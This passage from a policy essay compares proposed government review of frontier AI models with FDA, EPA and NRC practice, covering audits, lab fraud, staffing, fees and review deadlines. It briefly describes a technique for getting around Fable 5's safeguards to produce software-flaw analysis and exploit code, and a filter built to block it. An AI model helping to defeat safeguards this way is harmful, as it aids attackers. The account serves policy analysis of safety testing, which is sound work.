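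Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor needs access to people with technical expertise in AI safety and can see unredacted documents, but it mainly reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how good the developer's internal controls are. An auditor could catch a developer that skipped a promised test, but could also certify compliance if the developer's framework promised only 50 virology requests. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would instead have had licensed evaluators judge whether safeguards were adequate.

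The European Union has gone further than any of the three states. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using methods "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, or red teaming. These duties have applied since August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission's power to enforce these duties began on August 2, 2026.

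The Commission's AI Office can therefore find an evaluation inadequate even if it is complete and honest. For example, a developer that tested its model with only fifty plain-English requests, each tried once, would struggle to defend that as the state of the art. The office can ask for documents, and it can test the model itself if they don't settle the question. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine a developer that refuses.

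In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice that explains what a good evaluation involves. Developers that sign it agree to test with scientific rigor, try hard to draw out what a model can do, and bring in independent evaluators in many cases. They also agree not to release a model unless they consider its risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission that it complies with the act in another adequate way.

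| Law | In force in early December 2026? | Can officials penalize honest but weak testing? | Does a model need approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | No, unless it breaks the developer's own framework | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No, starts January 1, 2027 | No, unless it breaks the developer's own framework | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, starts in stages in 2027 and 2028 | No, unless it breaks the developer's own framework | No |
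| EU AI Act | Yes, for general-purpose models | Yes | No |

Like FDA, EU officials can judge whether a developer's tests were good enough, but unlike FDA, they don't have to approve a model before the developer can start selling it. Under the code, the developer sends the AI Office a report on a new model around the time of release. If the evidence turns out to be inconclusive, the model will already be on the market, and the Commission has to establish a violation before it can impose a fine.

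## How results are checked, how many people it takes and who pays

In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), of Northbrook, Illinois, ran more than a third of the toxicology tests in the United States. Chemical and drug companies sent IBT their products, and it tested them on rats and mice and reported the results. One animal room, which technicians called the Swamp, had a faulty watering system that sprayed the cages with cold mist and flooded the floor. *Faking It*, Schneider's 1983 investigation, reported that 80 percent of the animals in one study there died. IBT's staff replaced dead animals with new ones without recording the switch, and made up results for tests they had not done.

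FDA found problems with IBT's testing in 1976, when its investigator Adrian Gross read the laboratory's rat study of the arthritis drug naproxen and thought the results looked unrealistic. He went to the laboratory and asked for the raw data, where he repeatedly found the abbreviation "TBD/TDA", which stood for "too badly decomposed/technician destroyed animal". IBT had promised the drug's maker a 24-month study but had killed the rats after 22 months. Its report also gave results for final blood and urine tests that nobody had run.

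IBT had carried out about 22,000 studies, and companies had used more than 10,000 of them to get products onto the American market. Auditors rejected 618 of the 867 studies in one group. In 1983, after a seven-year review, EPA reported that only 16 percent of IBT's pesticide tests were valid. Companies had replaced only a few of the invalid tests, and farmers were still using most of the pesticides. That October a jury convicted three former IBT officials of fraud.

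IBT was an outside laboratory with no products to sell, but its clients could take their business elsewhere. A Justice Department investigator told Schneider that companies went to IBT because they knew they would get the results they wanted.

According to EPA's own account, it first checked whether the raw data supported each study's report, then whether the study met the agency's guidelines. It also searched each pesticide's files for other studies that could fill the gaps. That search took so long that in 1982 EPA stopped doing it and assumed that companies had to replace every invalid study unless they could show that a replacement wasn't needed.

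### Good laboratory practice

IBT was an extreme case, but *35 Years of GLP in Germany* recounts that inspections in the 1970s also found poor planning, untrained staff and missing records elsewhere. FDA responded with rules on good laboratory practice (GLP), which took effect in June 1979. Eleven days after the IBT verdict, EPA (1983) announced similar rules for tests of pesticides and industrial chemicals.

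A laboratory that follows GLP writes a plan before it starts a study, follows written procedures and keeps the raw data. A quality assurance unit, separate from the people running the study, inspects the work in progress. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice (Nonclinical Laboratories)* (2025), a manual for inspectors, tells them to visit laboratories about every two years, normally unannounced if the laboratory is commercial. Inspectors trace selected studies back to the raw data.

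They also ask for the master schedule, a list of all the laboratory's studies, which makes it harder to hide one that went badly. Hiding studies is a real problem. Axel Mie and Christina Rudén (2023) looked at 35 studies that companies had given to EPA on how pesticides affect the developing brain, and found that the companies had not given nine of them to European regulators.

EPA has had much less capacity to inspect. GAO found that EPA inspected 51 to 80 pesticide laboratories a year from 2009 to 2013, out of about 1,400. At that rate, it would take 18 to 27 years to visit them all once. Laboratories also get time to prepare. *EPA Good Laboratory Practice Program Regulatory Update* (Armstead, 2026) advises them to collect the raw data for the studies that EPA will audit and to rehearse the inspection.

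An inspector doesn't have to check everything. If a laboratory has faked one study in ten, an audit of five randomly chosen studies has a 41 percent chance of including a fake, and an audit of 20 has an 88 percent chance. But auditing a sample works only if the laboratory doesn't know in advance which studies the inspector will choose and the inspector can recognize a fake.

GLP makes it easier to verify a study's results, but a careful laboratory can still run the wrong experiment. This was at issue in a dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* objected that American and European regulators had relied on two industry-funded GLP studies and given much less weight to hundreds of government-funded studies that did not follow GLP. A reply, *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments*, argued that GLP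 studies deserve more confidence because they use well-tested methods and keep raw data that regulators can interpret for themselves. That is a good reason to want GLP, but it doesn't justify ignoring a study that looked for a harm the standard methods miss.

Most of these rules would suit AI evaluations. A developer could register each test before running it, record exactly which version of the model it used, and keep every transcript. A master schedule would show whether it had run a test ten times and reported only the best result. But the developer that tested its model with 50 virology requests could follow all of these rules, and its test would be just as weak.

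### How reviewers check the evidence

An FDA review team usually includes physicians, statisticians, toxicologists and chemists. The company submits the results for each patient, and FDA's statisticians rerun the main analysis. They also try other reasonable methods, such as counting every dropout as a treatment failure, to see whether the drug still appears to work.

Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with the journal articles about the same trials. FDA had judged 38 of the 74 (51 percent) to be positive, but 94 percent of the published trials appeared positive. Most of the unfavorable trials were never published, and some others were published as successes.

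FDA also sends inspectors to some of the clinics that ran the trials, often those that enrolled the most patients. In 2002, inspectors visited an Alabama doctor who had enrolled more than 400 people in a safety trial of telithromycin, an antibiotic related to solithromycin. They found signs of fraud, and she later went to prison. But the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services estimated in 2007 that FDA had inspected only about 1 percent of trial sites over the previous several years.

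At EPA, scientists write a "data evaluation record" for each major study, in which they summarize the methods and results and judge whether the study is acceptable. Contractors often write the first draft, and a second scientist checks the record. Reviewers can, and sometimes need to, reach a different conclusion from the laboratory's. In 2018, Mie and two colleagues reexamined a company's rat study of the insecticide chlorpyrifos. At every dose, they found changes in the size of part of the brain that the laboratory had not reported in its summary.

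NRC staff question the applicant, examine its calculations and run some of their own, using computer codes that the agency maintains. If the two sets disagree, the staff can ask why. A second set of calculations costs much less than a second experiment, but both codes could contain the same mistake about the physics. The NRC also inspects suppliers, because a sound design can fail if its parts are defective. In 2016, investigators found irregular manufacturing records going back decades at Le Creusot, a French forge that had supplied parts for more than a dozen US reactors.

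The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that Congress created, then reviews the most important applications. In 2020, it raised a problem with NuScale's first design. The cooling water contains boron, which slows the nuclear reaction. In some accidents, water would boil out of the core, leave its boron behind and condense elsewhere in the reactor. The committee worried that this nearly boron-free water could flow back into the core and restart the reaction. NuScale changed the design so the water would mix better.

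Reviewers of AI models would have a big advantage over all three agencies because they could repeat many tests within days and add harder ones of their own, whereas repeating a two-year rat study takes another two years. They would need the right version of the model, enough computing power and people who know what to try.

### Staff and budgets after the cuts

| | Staff | Budget | Main fee for a new product |
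|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 6,010 in its drug and biologics centers, December 2025 | $6.8 billion requested for the whole agency, fiscal 2026 | $4.68 million for an application with clinical data, fiscal 2026 |
| EPA pesticide office | Roughly 600 before the 2025 cuts | Taxes, company fees for each application and about $42 million a year in fees on existing products | A little over $1 million for a new ingredient used on food |
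| NRC | Roughly 2,800 before the 2025 departures | About $944 million, fiscal 2025 | $318 an hour, cut to $148 for advanced reactors from October 2025 |

FDA has lost the most reviewers. According to FDA's *Net Hiring Data (FY 2023-2027)*, its drug center had 6,044 employees in October 2024 and 4,888 at the end of 2025. The center that reviews vaccines and other biological products shrank from 1,373 to 1,122. Together the two centers lost 19 percent of their staff in 15 months, after two years of growth.

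Many FDA employees left after the Department of Health and Human Services announced in spring 2025 that it would lay off about 3,500 people at the agency. *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount* (Eglovitch, 2025) quotes the analyst Steven Grossman, who calculated that the remaining staff would have to be 20 percent more productive to do the same work. He thought that would take several years, if it was possible at all.

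Senior officials left too. Axios' *FDA reaches "tipping point" after high-level departures* (2025) reported that Richard Pazdur, the drug center's fourth director that year, left three weeks after taking the job. In May 2026, the FDA commissioner and the center's acting director were both pushed out, according to Al-Faruque's *This Week at FDA* (2026).

The FDA has found it hard to rebuild its staff. Its drug center hired people in early 2026 but lost even more, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's CDER, CBER Continue Hiring Staff, But More Continue To Leave*. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the agency still had over 1,000 open jobs in November.

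FDA reviewers met nearly all their deadlines for the 53 novel drugs the agency approved in 2025, despite staffing losses. This finding comes from an Endpoints News analysis described in The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026). The department said it had spared reviewers and inspectors from the layoffs, which may explain the result.

But the analysis covers only drugs that FDA approved, and meeting a deadline does not show that the review was thorough. A tired team could meet deadlines by asking fewer questions, and the effects might not appear for years. Pazdur and Janet Woodcock, another former head of the drug center, said in 2026 that the agency was strained and short of expertise (Precision Medicine Online's *Former FDA Officials Express Concerns Around Remaining Expertise, Political Influence at Agency*).

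EPA's total staff fell from 16,155 in January 2025 to 12,448 that July, by its own count. The agency also announced it would move scientists into its chemicals and pesticides office, where more than 12,000 pesticide reviews were overdue. Almost 200 people left the NRC between January and August 2025, according to the Financial Times. President Trump's May 2025 order on the NRC called for staff cuts but allowed the agency to add people who license new reactors. The order also required the NRC to reduce the advisory committee's work to the legal minimum, which could weaken the kind of check that caught the boron problem.

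An AI agency would face the same risk. Even if Congress gave it a strong law, a later administration could leave it with too few people to apply it.

### Do company fees bias the decisions?

In 1992, Congress first let FDA charge drug companies for reviews, and FDA committed to meeting deadlines in return. Fees now pay for about two-thirds of FDA's work on human drugs. Critics worry that an agency will go easy on the companies that fund it.

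The way FDA collects fees removes the most direct financial incentive to approve drugs. A company pays when it applies, whether or not FDA approves the drug. Companies also pay annual fees on drugs already on sale, but Congress sets the total by formula and FDA divides that total among the companies, so approving one more drug does not increase the agency's budget.

Industry has more influence over the terms of the program. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before it does, FDA negotiates deadlines, meetings and staffing with the companies. Al-Faruque reported that FDA and the companies finished the latest round in May 2026. The current program expires in September 2027, and FDA could not easily do without the money.

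Evidence that fees bias reviewers is suggestive at best. In a survey that the health department's inspector general published in 2003, 18 percent of the drug reviewers who responded said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite their reservations. Fewer than half of those surveyed responded, and the pressure could have come from deadlines, managers or politicians rather than from fees.

If fees had made FDA careless, it might have approved more drugs that later proved too dangerous to sell. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that companies withdrew 3.1 percent of new drugs for safety reasons in the eight years before FDA began charging fees, and 3.5 percent in the eight years after. The difference is too small to show much, since each percentage represents only a few withdrawals. Withdrawals are also a poor measure of bias, because most drugs that FDA should not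 have approved would work badly and stay on the market.

The benefit of the fees, faster approval, is easier to see. The median approval time for a new kind of drug under standard review fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 19 months in 2001, partly because FDA used the money to hire reviewers. Deadlines were introduced with the fees, so the two effects are hard to separate.

The NRC bills most applicants by the hour. Because an applicant pays for every question, it has reason to complain about unnecessary ones, and a small company may run out of money before it has answered the important ones. Congress responded by cutting the hourly rate for advanced reactors. A fixed fee is easier to plan for, but a company pays the same for a confusing application as for a clear one.

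The biggest problem with funding an AI agency through fees may be that so few companies would pay them. Hundreds of companies pay FDA's drug fees. If six developers shared the cost of an AI agency equally, each would provide about 17 percent of its budget, and the agency would lose that share if one of them stopped developing frontier models. Congress could protect the agency with a reserve fund, or pay for its core staff from taxes and use fees only for extra reviewers.

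### What the AI institutes have to work with

Governments already employ people to test frontier models, but far fewer than they employ to review drugs. The staff and budget figures below are from 2024 and 2025.

| | Staff | Money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Dozens | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | Voluntary agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million a year | Voluntary agreements |
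| EU AI Office | More than 125, including lawyers and policy staff | General EU funds, plus about €9 million for outside technical help | Can demand access |

The British institute has the most experience. By late 2025, it had tested more than 30 models, some before release, and it can use government supercomputers. But an agency with a supercomputer still needs developers to give it access to their models. Developers usually keep the model on their own servers and let testers send it requests. The developers may then be able to see the test questions, and the testers have to trust that the model they are testing is the one that will go on sale.

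The EU AI Office can order developers to give it access, including to source code, and can fine those that refuse. But its staff also have to write guidance and apply the rest of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The office plans to buy much of its testing expertise from contractors.

Under a June 2026 US executive order, participating developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before selected partners get them. The National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the classified standard for which models are dangerously capable at hacking, then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch the agency's mistakes. The FDA also writes the standards it applies, but it publishes them, and outside scientists and courts can examine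 its reasons.

The Federation proposes that research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluation standards. These centers work under long-term government contracts that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. They also have secure buildings and staff who already work with the NSA. Using these centers would add time and cost, but it would probably be quicker than building a new laboratory.

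### How many reviewers would an AI agency need?

A simple formula gives a first estimate:

reviewers = submissions per year × hours per submission ÷ hours one reviewer works on submissions per year

Suppose six developers each submit five models a year, and each of the 30 submissions takes 4,000 hours to review. If a reviewer has 1,500 hours a year for this work after leave, training and meetings, the agency would need 30 × 4,000 ÷ 1,500 = 80 reviewers.

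The 4,000 hours are an assumption. They might include 2,400 hours to read transcripts and rerun the developer's tests, 800 for the agency's own tests, 400 to check the safeguards and 400 to write the decision. Judging by real reviews, the total could be much higher.

If 100 technical staff at the British institute each worked 1,500 hours a year and together tested 15 models, they would spend 10,000 hours on each model. This is probably an overestimate, because the staff also do research and the institute was smaller at first.

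The application fee for a drug is $4.68 million. If a reviewer costs FDA $350,000 a year, including overhead, the fee would pay for about 13 years of one person's work, or 20,000 hours. This is only the likely scale of the work in a review, because Congress did not set the fee to match a review's cost.

The Government Accountability Office reported in 2015 that certifying a new reactor design cost $50 million to $75 million in NRC fees. At the NRC's rate at the time, about $280 an hour, that is 180,000 to 270,000 staff hours. This assumes the fees paid only for staff time, but some paid for contractors.

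| Basis for the estimate | Hours per submission | Reviewers for 30 submissions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed AI review | 4,000 | 80 |
| UK institute's time per model, at most | 10,000 | 200 |
| FDA's application fee | 20,000 | 400 |
| NRC's fees for a new reactor design | 180,000 to 270,000 | 3,600 to 5,400 |

The last row would require more people than the entire NRC employs. The NRC has enough staff to review designs in depth because it receives few new ones and takes years to review each. An AI agency could not review every model in that depth, but it might review one entirely new kind of model thoroughly and spend much less time on similar ones that followed.

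The formula also assumes that submissions arrive evenly through the year. A reviewer who works 1,500 hours a year averages 125 hours a month, so it would take 32 people to finish a 4,000-hour review in a month. If five developers submitted models in the same month, the agency would need 160 people, twice the number it needs on average. It could hire more staff than it usually needs, borrow them from elsewhere or make some developers wait.

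Reviewers also can't all do each other's work. An agency with 80 reviewers might have 20 for each of the four main risks, and its virologists could not help much if it faced difficult questions about hacking for three models at once. It would also need managers, lawyers, inspectors and computer staff. One of these for every two reviewers would bring the total to 120 people. At $400,000 each, including overhead, they would cost $48 million a year, or $1.6 million per submission, which is about a third of FDA's application fee.

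Computing could cost more than staff. A refusal test with 300 million requests would cost about $6.5 million per model, or $195 million for 30 models. The agency would probably run such a test on only a few models, or require developers to provide the computing power for free.

### Finding people to do the work

Eighty reviewers would be a small staff for a government agency, but they would be hard to find because few people know both how to get dangerous answers out of a frontier model and how to judge whether those answers would work in a laboratory. AI developers want to hire the same people. Ordinary federal salaries stop a little below $200,000, while a leading AI company can pay an experienced researcher several times as much.

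In 2016, Congress let the FDA pay some scientists more than the usual limit, up to the president's salary of $400,000. It could give an AI agency the same power. The agency could also offer short appointments, as universities do for visiting researchers, but it would then keep losing people who had just learned the job.

Higher pay would not remove conflicts of interest. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) followed FDA reviewers of drugs for cancer and blood diseases. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies. A reviewer who hopes for such a job has a reason not to antagonize those companies. The study doesn't show that the reviewers who left had been lenient, since a company might prefer to hire a tough reviewer who knows what the FDA will ask for.

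AI policy already has similar overlaps. *Trust but Verify*, the report on California's law, notes that one of its authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another author now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of AI safety incidents under that law. In such a small field, a ban on hiring anyone with industry ties would exclude many of the best candidates.

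An agency can instead keep reviewers off their former employers' models and make them wait before taking a job with a company they have reviewed. FDA also bars most of its staff from owning shares in drug companies. A similar rule would matter even more for AI, because many researchers hold shares in the developers they have worked for. Federal law lets new officials postpone the tax on shares they have to sell, which makes the rule easier to accept.

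### Could AI check the tests?

FDA is already trying to save time with AI. In June 2025, it gave its staff a tool called Elsa that can summarize documents and compare product labels. Some employees told CNN the following month that Elsa had made up studies. The administration's 2026 budget request relied partly on AI to offset lower FDA funding, according to Mezher (2025), in *FDA proposes FY 2026 budget; Makary offers details on staff attrition*.

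Models have improved greatly since then, and they are suited to much of the work of checking AI evaluations. They can rerun an analysis, compare every number in a system card with the raw data, and read transcripts for answers that the developer's grader missed. Reading 10,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take a person 833 hours.

If AI did three-quarters of the 2,400 hours of reading and rerunning in the example, and people spent 300 hours checking its work, each review would take 2,500 hours instead of 4,000, and the agency would need 50 reviewers instead of 80. AI would save much less time on the remaining tasks, such as deciding whether the developer had tested for the right dangers.

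The agency would also have to trust the model that did the checking. If it came from the developer under review, it might miss the same things as the model it was checking, or judge that model too leniently. Using models from several developers would help, but they could still share weaknesses, because developers train them in similar ways on much of the same text.

Officials could measure how often the checker fails by hiding known errors in the files. If the checker found all 100 of 100 hidden errors, the rule of three suggests that it misses fewer than about 3 percent of errors like those. Real errors may be harder to spot, especially if someone has invented data to look normal. Schneider reports that a pathologist at IBT thought naproxen had damaged the rats' stomachs, then changed his mind after seeing normal blood results that his colleagues had made up.

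## How long review takes, and what delay and haste cost

FDA aims to decide on a new kind of drug within a year of receiving the application. It has two months to check that the application is complete and ten more to review it, or six if the drug could greatly improve the treatment of a serious disease. Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates*, a tracker of pending applications, notes that FDA may take another three months if the company submits major new material during the review.

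FDA agreed to these goals in return for company fees, and it promises to meet each one at least 90 percent of the time. It reported doing so on eight of its ten review goals for fiscal 2023 applications and on all ten for fiscal 2024. A refusal counts as a decision, so FDA can meet a goal without approving the drug. If the company resubmits with substantial new data, FDA's goal is to decide within six months of the resubmission. The median time from submission to approval was 11.7 months for the novel drugs FDA approved in 2024, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*.

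EPA's deadlines for pesticide decisions come from a fee law that Congress last renewed in 2022. The agency has about four months to decide on a near copy of a pesticide already on sale, and 36 months for a new active ingredient that farmers will use on food. The review period starts about three weeks after EPA receives the application and fee. EPA and the company can agree on a later date, and EPA counts a decision by that date as on time, so its on-time rate is a poor measure of how long companies wait. Since 2022, EPA has also had to study the effects on endangered species before approving most new active ingredients. More than 12,000 pesticide reviews of all kinds were overdue in 2025.

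The NRC has taken the longest. NuScale applied for certification of its first reactor design at the end of 2016, after eight years of preliminary talks. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017 and finished its safety review in August 2020, but it then had to write the certification into its regulations, which took until January 2023. The review of NuScale's current design was faster, with the application accepted in July 2023 and approved in May 2025. Reviewers already knew the earlier design, and NuScale had asked for a form of approval that doesn't require a new regulation.

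In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gives the NRC 18 months to decide whether a company may build and operate a new reactor. The period starts with the first required step, and the NRC can extend it only if the applicant causes the delay. The order enforces the limit by capping the hourly fees the NRC can collect. TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. The NRC finished the safety review in December 2025, about 18 months after accepting the application, and issued a construction permit in March 2026. TerraPower still needs a separate license to operate the plant.

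| | Time allowed | Clock starts | What can extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, new kind of drug | 10 months, or 6 with priority | Two months after submission | Major new material from the company |
| EPA, new ingredient for food crops | 36 months | About three weeks after submission | Agreement with the company |
| NRC, new reactor | 18 months | First required step | Delay by the applicant |

### The years before the application

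Bringing a drug to market takes years, and most of that time passes before FDA begins its review. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues (2016) found that successful drugs spent an average of 81 months in human trials before the company applied for approval, and another 16 months waiting for it. If FDA had halved its review time, patients would have had these drugs eight months sooner, but still more than seven years after human trials began.

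The consulting firm Phillips McDougall estimated in 2016 that a new pesticide took about 11 years to go from the laboratory to its first sale.

Regulation also causes some of this earlier delay, because companies run many of the studies only to satisfy the agency. But they would do some testing anyway, so regulation doesn't account for all 81 months.

For AI models, by contrast, review would take longer than testing. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes "multiple weeks" of finding and fixing weaknesses in that model's safeguards before a limited release in June 2026. A ten-month review would have lasted several times as long.

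### Decisions in one or two months

In June 2025, FDA announced that it would give some companies a "national priority voucher" that entitled them to a decision within one to two months. A team of senior officials would consider the evidence together, instead of each discipline finishing its own review first. FDA awarded the first nine vouchers in October 2025.

The short review period doesn't include all of the review work. A company has to submit its manufacturing data and proposed label at least 60 days before the rest of its application, so reviewers can start early.

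FDA made its first decision under the program in December 2025, approving a long-established antibiotic that a company planned to make in the United States. On April 1, 2026, it approved orforglipron, Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill, 50 days after filing by the agency's count and 294 days before its ordinary deadline. But Reuters reported in January that FDA had postponed decisions on several other voucher drugs while reviewers looked into questions about safety and effectiveness. In February, FDA refused to approve Disc Medicine's drug for a rare disease that makes sunlight painful. It accepted that the drug lowered a substance in the blood linked to the disease, but wanted better evidence that this helped patients.

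The refusal shows that FDA can still judge evidence inadequate even when its review is very short. It is too early to know whether the approvals were sound, because a rare side effect might take years to appear. FDA has also given vouchers to companies, including Lilly, that agreed to lower their prices, though lower prices don't make a drug's safety any quicker to judge.

### How many people die waiting for a drug?

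Beta blockers are the usual example of a deadly delay in drug approval. According to Out of Control's essay, the FDA first approved one, propranolol, three years after Europeans had it. The essay cites expert estimates that delays to these drugs caused thousands of deaths a year, but doesn't explain how the experts made those estimates.

To estimate how many deaths FDA delays cause, researchers usually multiply the estimated number of lives a drug saves each year by the number of years Americans waited for it after patients elsewhere had it. Dale Gieringer used this method in a 1985 *Cato Journal* article and estimated that FDA's delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade, while its extra caution compared with other countries prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties.

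Estimates of the lives lost to delay depend heavily on when the delay began. In November 1981, FDA approved the beta blocker timolol for people who had survived a heart attack, and officials thought it might save as many as 10,000 lives a year. Other countries had sold timolol for years to treat high blood pressure, and counting seven years of delay gives 70,000 lives lost. However, the Norwegian trial that established timolol's benefit for heart attack survivors was not published until April 1981. Of its 1,884 patients, 152 died on a placebo and 98 on timolol. If the delay is counted from that publication, it lasted seven months and the estimate falls to about 6,000 lives, even assuming every doctor would have prescribed the drug immediately.

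An estimate should also subtract the harm that the same caution prevented by keeping out bad drugs. The FDA never approved another beta blocker, practolol, which British doctors could prescribe from 1970. Its maker withdrew it from general use a few years later because it had damaged some patients' eyes and blinded a few of them.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that, where fees had made reviews faster, earlier access to drugs was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000. They calculated the benefit by estimating how much the earlier sales were worth to patients and companies and converting the money into years of life, not by counting patients who lived longer. Their upper limit for harm came from drugs that companies had withdrawn for safety reasons, so it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed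 on the market.

These studies support the claim that delay can kill many people, though the numbers are uncertain. They mostly measure delays to drugs that turned out to work, and nobody could know for certain that they would while the FDA was reviewing them.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Haste has drawbacks too. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that after FDA accepted deadlines in 1992, approvals bunched up in the weeks before each deadline. They then compared drugs that FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times.

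| Later problem | Odds compared with other drugs | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Company withdrew the drug for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| FDA added its most serious warning to the label | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Company stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The ranges are wide because few drugs had these problems. The first result is consistent with anything from a small increase in withdrawals to a very large one.

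FDA officials disputed the study in a letter to the same journal. They wrote that it had misclassified some drugs, and that the link was no longer statistically significant when they used the agency's own data. Carpenter and his coauthors corrected some of their data but stood by the general finding. In 2012, Carpenter and another group of coauthors published a larger analysis, which again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

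Neither study proves that the rush caused the problems, because reviewers may finish the easy applications early and leave the difficult drugs for the final weeks. But the comparison group also included drugs approved after the deadline, and many of those were difficult too. If difficulty were the whole explanation, these later approvals should have had a rate of problems similar to that of drugs approved just before the deadline.

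Cassie Frank and colleagues (2014) compared drugs approved before and after the fee law. Within 16 years of approval, about 27 percent of the later drugs had received a new serious warning or left the market, compared with about 21 percent of the earlier ones. FDA also became quicker to issue warnings during those years, so the difference is weaker evidence of hasty review.

A deadline is less risky if reviewers can refuse an application or extend the review when they run out of time. The FDA can do both. The NRC can refuse an application under its 18-month limit, but it loses fees if it needs longer to answer its own questions. President Trump set up a review for AI models that has a time limit but doesn't end in a formal decision.

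### The June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review in which the NSA decides which models are dangerously good at hacking. The order's full text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), would also have officials help choose the "trusted partners" who get early access to a model. The government would have access for up to 30 days before those partners do, and the public may get the model some time after them.

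The length of the review was a compromise. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order does not specify what would make a model safe enough to release. Its provisions on model review also cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On paper, a developer could therefore ignore the review, or take part and then release the model regardless of what officials found.

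### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

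Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reported that the government had not published the letter. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. It said the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing those safeguards in the weeks before the release.

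Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the government's concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that some of its older models, and models from other companies, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. This suggests that Fable gave an attacker little new help in this case. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though the government published no evidence against it.

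Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The department lifted the controls on June 30. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments, including giving officials earlier access to new models and telling them quickly about serious ways around the safeguards. Fable had been unavailable for 18 days by then, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

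Nobody had said in advance whether blocking the technique 99 percent of the time would be enough. At exactly 99 percent, a person who tried it 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once, if the attempts were independent. Anthropic thinks the few answers that get through are too vague to help an attacker. The new filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often, so the fix continued to cause problems after the delay was over.

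Anthropic acknowledged that the industry has no agreed way to judge how serious a failure of this kind is. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a failure by how much it helps an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Officials could eventually use such a scale to justify stopping one model and not another.

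### OpenAI's limited preview

The government made its next request before a model's release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that White House officials had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. According to Axios, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

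OpenAI started the preview the next day. The government had approved the roughly 20 companies that took part, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It agreed to the arrangement as a temporary step but objected to making it permanent, arguing that the restrictions kept the model from people who needed it, including those who defend computer networks.

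CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a public launch. A White House official disputed this, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce and treasury secretaries, and Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported that the talks led to many changes. As with Fable, the government announced no standard that the model had failed in June or met in July.

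### The unpublished framework

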